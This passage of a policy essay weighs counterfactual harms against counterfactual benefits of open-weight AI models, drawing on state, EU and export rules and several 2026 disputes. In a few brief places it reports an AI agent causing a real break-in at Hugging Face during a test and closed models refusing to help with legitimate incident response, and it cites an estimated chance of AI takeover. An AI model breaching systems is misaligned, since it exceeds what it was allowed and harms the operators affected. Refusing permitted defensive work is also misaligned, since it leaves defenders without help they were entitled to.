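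In the invented case, the 30 papers would not be comparable in quality to a model that can also answer many other questions, but the open-weight model might be. If a Chinese company had published it, the first two conditions would be easy to meet. Copies are unlimited, so the third would depend on whether buyers had enough computers to run them. Most of the argument would be about quality. If an American company had published it, the claim would seem to fail the second condition, even though foreigners could download the model just as easily.

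### The order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The models were available again on July 1.

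These terms don't show the department's grounds, or whether officials asked if foreign customers could get an equally good model elsewhere. The foreign availability procedures would not have required them to ask. Exporters use those procedures to challenge an existing control or BIS's refusal of a licence, and they don't require a finding before the department imposes a control. The models were also available again after 19 days, while a finding can take four months.

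A claim by Anthropic would probably have failed in June, because open-weight models were still months behind in hacking and comparable quality would have been hard to show. The UK AI Security Institute's December results for Kimi K3.1 Pro would make a claim about hacking much stronger, though they provide little evidence about the models' other abilities.

### Who has to prove it

The table shows how each rule would treat the open-weight model in the invented case.

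| Rule | Does it make the answer "already available"? | Who judges | What changes the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | The developer at first, then possibly a court | New public sources other than AI models |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Only if it is not a covered model | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | New public sources, including cheaper AI models |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Not automatically | The developer before release, possibly a court afterwards | The facts of each case |
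| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unclear | The developer, with licensed outside assessors for the largest companies | Possibly any new public model |
| EU Code, security | Only if it is better than the new model overall | The developer | Any better open-weight model |
| EU Code, safety | Unclear | The developer | Unclear |
| Foreign availability | Possibly, if it is foreign | The Secretary of Commerce, on evidence from the exporter and BIS | A new finding by the Secretary |

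Only the export rules clearly require the party that benefits from a claim of availability to support it with evidence. SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove that information was public, although it does assign the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Legislators could have required similar proof from a developer who claims that its model's answer was available elsewhere.

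It may be hard to penalise a developer for getting this wrong, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Outsiders may also be unable to check the claim. The best proof that an answer was public would be a list of the 30 papers, but that list would help an attacker. The act lets developers remove details from published documents to protect public safety, though they must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it.

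California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. New York has more room to adjust its law because a new state office can adopt rules to carry it out, and those rules might clarify "substantially similar form". From 2028, the office's yearly reports must also include any changes to the law that it recommends. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, even if smaller models became more dangerous.

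The rules would also react at very different speeds. Suppose the open-weight model comes out four months after the new model and is slightly better. Under SB 53, the developer's duties don't change. Under the EU Code, as METR interprets it, the duty to protect the new model's weights ends almost at once. Under the export rules, the exporter could file a claim that month and get a decision about eight months after the new model's release, if BIS began its assessment immediately. A presidential override could then keep the control in place for another year and a half. By then, the exporter would probably want to sell a newer model, which would need a new claim.

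## Discounting harms but not benefits

People who defend the release of a risky model often argue that attackers could do the same harm with other tools. Many arguments about AI discount the harms but count the benefits in full. If the availability of other tools is a reason to discount the harms, it is also a reason to discount the benefits, because honest users can often switch to other tools too.

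Suppose a model would do 100 units of harm and 120 units of good a year if nobody had an alternative to it, but half of the attackers and 80% of the honest users have an equally good substitute. Whether the model appears to add more good than harm depends on whose substitutes the analyst counts.

| Substitutes counted | Harm | Benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Attackers' only | 50 | 120 | +70 |
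| Honest users' only | 100 | 24 | −76 |
| Both | 50 | 24 | −26 |

The release is a net loss when we discount both harms and benefits, because most of the 120 units of benefit would have come from other tools anyway. Discounting only the harms makes the release look excellent.

Discounting both harms and benefits doesn't always change the conclusion. If the same share of both groups had substitutes, harm and benefit would shrink by the same proportion, so the benefit would still be larger. In this example, the release does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 58% of honest users have a substitute. The quality of the substitutes matters too. If 80% of honest users have a substitute that gives them only 70% of the benefit, the model adds 52.8 units of good (120 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7)), slightly more than the harm it adds.

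### Benefits without a baseline

Reflection AI used what it calls a marginal risk framework for its open-weight model Beam, and concluded that Beam added little risk beyond that of comparable open models. The company also wrote that open weights let researchers inspect models, stress-test them and find their weaknesses, and that openness spreads the gains from AI among many people. The 12 open models it compared Beam with already offered these benefits. If the company discounts nearly all of Beam's risk because those models exist, it should discount much of this benefit too.

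Reflection AI's report does contain evidence of what Beam adds. The company says Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power of many similar models and advances the state of the art for Western open models. A hospital with little hardware, or an agency that may not use Chinese software, could gain something from Beam that it couldn't get before. But Beam would also be cheaper for attackers to run, and a comparison of test scores doesn't measure that.

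Researchers also treat harms and benefits differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness against existing alternatives, such as closed models. The same passage lists gains in research, innovation and transparency without that comparison. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the benefits of open-weight models clear and their counterfactual risk unclear. The benefits may look clearer partly because fewer people have asked whether those benefits would occur anyway.

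Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps only to risks, but they were more careful than most about the benefits. They noted that some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback that helps improve closed models. However, they compared open models with closed ones, which is the right comparison for a law that would cover all open models. A company deciding whether to publish another open model needs to know what that model would add to the open models people already have.

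In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to measure both harms and benefits against a baseline, weighing the added risk of open weights against the added benefit. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai. Their own list of 13 benefits of open weights has no baseline, but they point out that staged release and access for vetted researchers preserve many of the benefits of openness. By that reasoning, a company should credit full publication only with the benefits that more limited access couldn't provide.

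### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3, including Nvidia, Google and Meta. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent the government from imposing limits in the name of safety.

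The letter does have a baseline for some benefits. It argues that open weights let a business keep control of its data and avoid training its own model or paying for a leading closed one. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall them, but gives no estimate. Its main answer is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. In the ledger, this amounts to claiming that only attackers have a substitute for open weights.

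That was true of only some defenders. Mozilla was already using Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview to fix Firefox in April, four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A small company that Anthropic hadn't invited couldn't use Mythos Preview.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument about safeguards on closed models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already handle. He cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to help. If the claim is right, loosening the safeguards on American models would help attackers little because they can already use Kimi K3, but it would have helped this developer little for the same reason. The remaining benefit, which Sacks also mentioned, is that American companies would keep more customers,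 but this is much smaller than the benefit of safer software.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a reply that Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight AI. Both sides had money at stake, since many signatories sell chips, hosting or software for open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

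Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would restrict only honest users, so in this case we should count a loss of benefit and almost no reduction in harm. If it stopped every honest user of the invented model and no attackers, it would remove 24 units of benefit and prevent no harm.

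He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he didn't accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions.

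Testing can settle only part of the dispute, because the balance of harms and benefits depends both on what a model can do and on what attackers and honest users would do without it. Amodei's category of harmless open models may also be shrinking. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August, the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 the same month.

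### The reverse error

Critics of open models can make the opposite mistake. They count everything an attacker might do with the weights, without subtracting what the attacker could already do, but they discount the benefits on the grounds that honest users could get them in a safer way. In the ledger, they would be comparing 100 units of harm with 24 of benefit.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) comes close to this. Its subtitle includes "alternative methods for pursuing open-source objectives", so it looks for substitutes on the benefit side. But when Kapoor and colleagues graded its analysis of cyberattacks, they found no account of the risk that existed without open models and no evidence that open models added to it. Elsewhere, the paper does discuss whether attackers and defenders might already have the knowledge that a publication contains, so it isn't a pure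 case.

The safer alternatives that critics of open models propose may not exist yet. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that current closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies their inner workings. Companies could improve this by giving researchers deeper access, but an access programme can't replace open models before a company has set it up. Critics of openness should have to meet the same standard of proof as a developer who says attackers will soon have an equally good model.

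A developer can also discount the danger it creates more heavily than its safety work, by saying that rivals would build the same system anyway but that nobody else would do its safety research. Anthropic's warning that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do such research is open to the objection that others might do some of it instead. If a company with 100 safety researchers closed, and 70 of them went on to do equally good work elsewhere, the company could claim credit only for the work of the other 30. It could claim more if the 70 did less valuable work without access to its unreleased models, since such access is a real advantage of working at a leading company.

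Reflection AI says that improving safety is one of its reasons for building open models, and it has promised to publish its safety tests. Other developers could use those tests without Beam's weights, so the tests are a benefit of the company's safety work, not of its decision to publish the model.

### Different substitutes for attackers and defenders

The best reason for discounting harms and benefits unequally is that attackers and honest users often have different substitutes. This difference justifies using a different percentage for each side, but not setting either percentage to zero without evidence.

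There is some evidence on substitutes for open models in research. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, draws on more than 250 publications that needed access to model weights and more than 130 that used closed models. It identifies eight kinds of use, of which five require the weights, two mostly require them and one doesn't. Many researchers therefore can't easily replace an open model with a closed one, but they may be able to use another open model. Someone studying how to compress models, for example, can probably choose among a dozen. The study counts kinds of use, so it doesn't show how many people depend on each or how valuable their work is.

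Defenders can lack a closed substitute for an open-weight model. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in, closed models refused to help, and the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Running it on its own machines also let the company keep the attacker's data and any exposed credentials in-house. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) contrasts the refusals with the attacker's freedom from any usage policy.

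At that point the company didn't know which model the attacker had used. Days later, OpenAI admitted that its own agent software had caused the break-in during a test (Willison, 2026). The case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model under their own control, but it isn't evidence about what criminals use. It also supports having at least one good open model, but that is a weaker claim than saying each new open model adds a lot.

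For everyday work, an open model's benefits usually deserve a larger discount than its harms, because honest users can use a closed model instead. A closed model will help them translate a letter or write a spreadsheet formula, but if its safeguards work, it will refuse to help a criminal plan an attack.

The choice of examples can also bias the comparison. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Amodei's reply, argued that restrictions won't stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities, and that open models remain important for analysing sensitive data, for regulated work and for authorised security testing. Both claims are probably true, but they cover only the attackers most likely to have substitutes and some of the honest users least likely to have them. A full estimate would also have to include novice attackers and people who use a chatbot for recipes.

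Nobody has good figures for either share, so the ledger's 80% would be a guess for a real model. According to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), there has been little empirical research into why users choose open models.

### One attacker and many users

The usual discount for substitutes still works when a catastrophe may need only one attacker, even if the benefits may need many users. Suppose that ten people would each have a 1% chance a year of starting an epidemic if they had a certain model. Five of them could do just as well with a substitute, and the other five would have no chance without the model. The yearly chance of at least one epidemic is about 4.9% without the model and 9.6% with it, so the release adds 4.7 percentage points, roughly half of the total. When the harm is this large, many expected deaths can remain even after a high discount.

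The need for many users matters more when estimating the gross benefit, before any discount. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some defences work only if many people adopt them. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices, hotels and apartment buildings. The researcher said there was no simple and completely effective remedy except to replace the system. An attacker needed only one building, whereas the defensive benefit depended on many owners paying for new locks. Anyone who claims that publication helps defenders should estimate how many of them will act on it. But once the ledger's 120 units reflect that estimate, the need for many users is no longer a reason to discount benefits differently from harms.

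### Harms that nobody can undo

A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't take back weights it has published. Tse and colleagues consider this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing the risk of open models. It makes waiting valuable, but its value depends on how much benefit people lose in the meantime.

Suppose that another model offers the same benefits as the one in the ledger and seems to add no harm, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it would do 300 units of harm. Six months of outside testing would reveal whether it would. Waiting for the tests prevents 30 units of harm on average and gives up 12 units of added benefit, half of the yearly 24, so it is worthwhile. A developer who counted all 120 units of yearly benefit would put the loss from waiting at 60 and publish at once.

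Irreversibility matters less when attackers can easily switch to an equally dangerous model that is already public. Losing a benefit can be irreversible too, since a patient who dies while waiting for a better tool can't use it later.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for worrying less about acting too late, because it predicts that small disasters will come before large ones and that governments will respond to them. AI should make a biological attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state groups is zero. The essay concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small disaster before a large one becomes possible. A ban after the first attack also couldn't recall the weights that made it possible, so it would help only if the models already published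 couldn't enable a much worse attack.

### Causing harm and withholding help

Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to help. Someone with this view might count each unit of harm twice, which would change the consistent comparison from 50 against 24 to 100 against 24. This view is a reason not to discount only the harms, because doing so shrinks the side that should get extra weight under it.

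The same view gives more support to discounting benefits but not harms. We usually think a duty to help lapses once someone else is helping, but a duty not to harm doesn't clearly lapse just because someone else would do the same harm. Glover's bandits can't excuse themselves by citing what the other bandits do. A person could therefore defend counting all of the harm but only the added benefit, although this would be a mistake when predicting the effects of a release.

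This defence is weaker when the harm comes from misuse. A developer who publishes weights makes attacks easier, but other people decide to carry them out, and the developer's share of the responsibility is debatable. Governments also have less reason to rely on the distinction. A regulator choosing between two rules for the whole industry is responsible for the benefits each rule prevents as well as the harms it allows.

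### Expected deaths against safety research

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post, applies much of this reasoning to biological weapons. It considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make such weapons, a capability that Anthropic couldn't rule out for Claude Opus 4. It estimates that open models with this capability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation.

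That figure comes mostly from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. The author estimates that COVID killed about 30 million people and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a pandemic deadlier than COVID. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent terrorists there are.

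The post compares the deaths and the economic benefits with a world in which companies release such models only in closed form. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% of economic output beyond what the same models would add in closed form. The author doubts that they would, and so considers the releases harmful if there are no other effects to weigh.

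However, the author thinks open weights also affect a larger risk. They help researchers outside the AI companies study how to keep AI under human control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. To prevent as many deaths as they cause, open weights would need to reduce this toll by only one part in 16,000 for each year they are available.

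A change that small could easily go in the other direction. The author accepts that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which is probably bad on balance. A commenter added that open weights would give more actors, such as North Korea, near-leading AI abilities. The author still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, but calls the releases "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and declines to advocate them. The author also says the benefits would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

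Another commenter questioned whether safety researchers use the largest open models, having found little sign of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 in safety research. The commenter thought researchers mostly worked with much smaller models, which become dangerous later than large ones. If 90% of the research would continue with small models, the research as a whole would have to reduce expected deaths by one part in 1,600 to justify publishing the large ones. The author replied that some researchers do use fairly large models and that more probably will. Both claims are impressions, and a count of the models used in recent safety papers would be better evidence.

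The estimate of 100,000 deaths compares a world with such open models to a world without any, so it doesn't apply again to each new release. If a model at this level is already public, the next one probably adds far fewer deaths, but also far less safety research.
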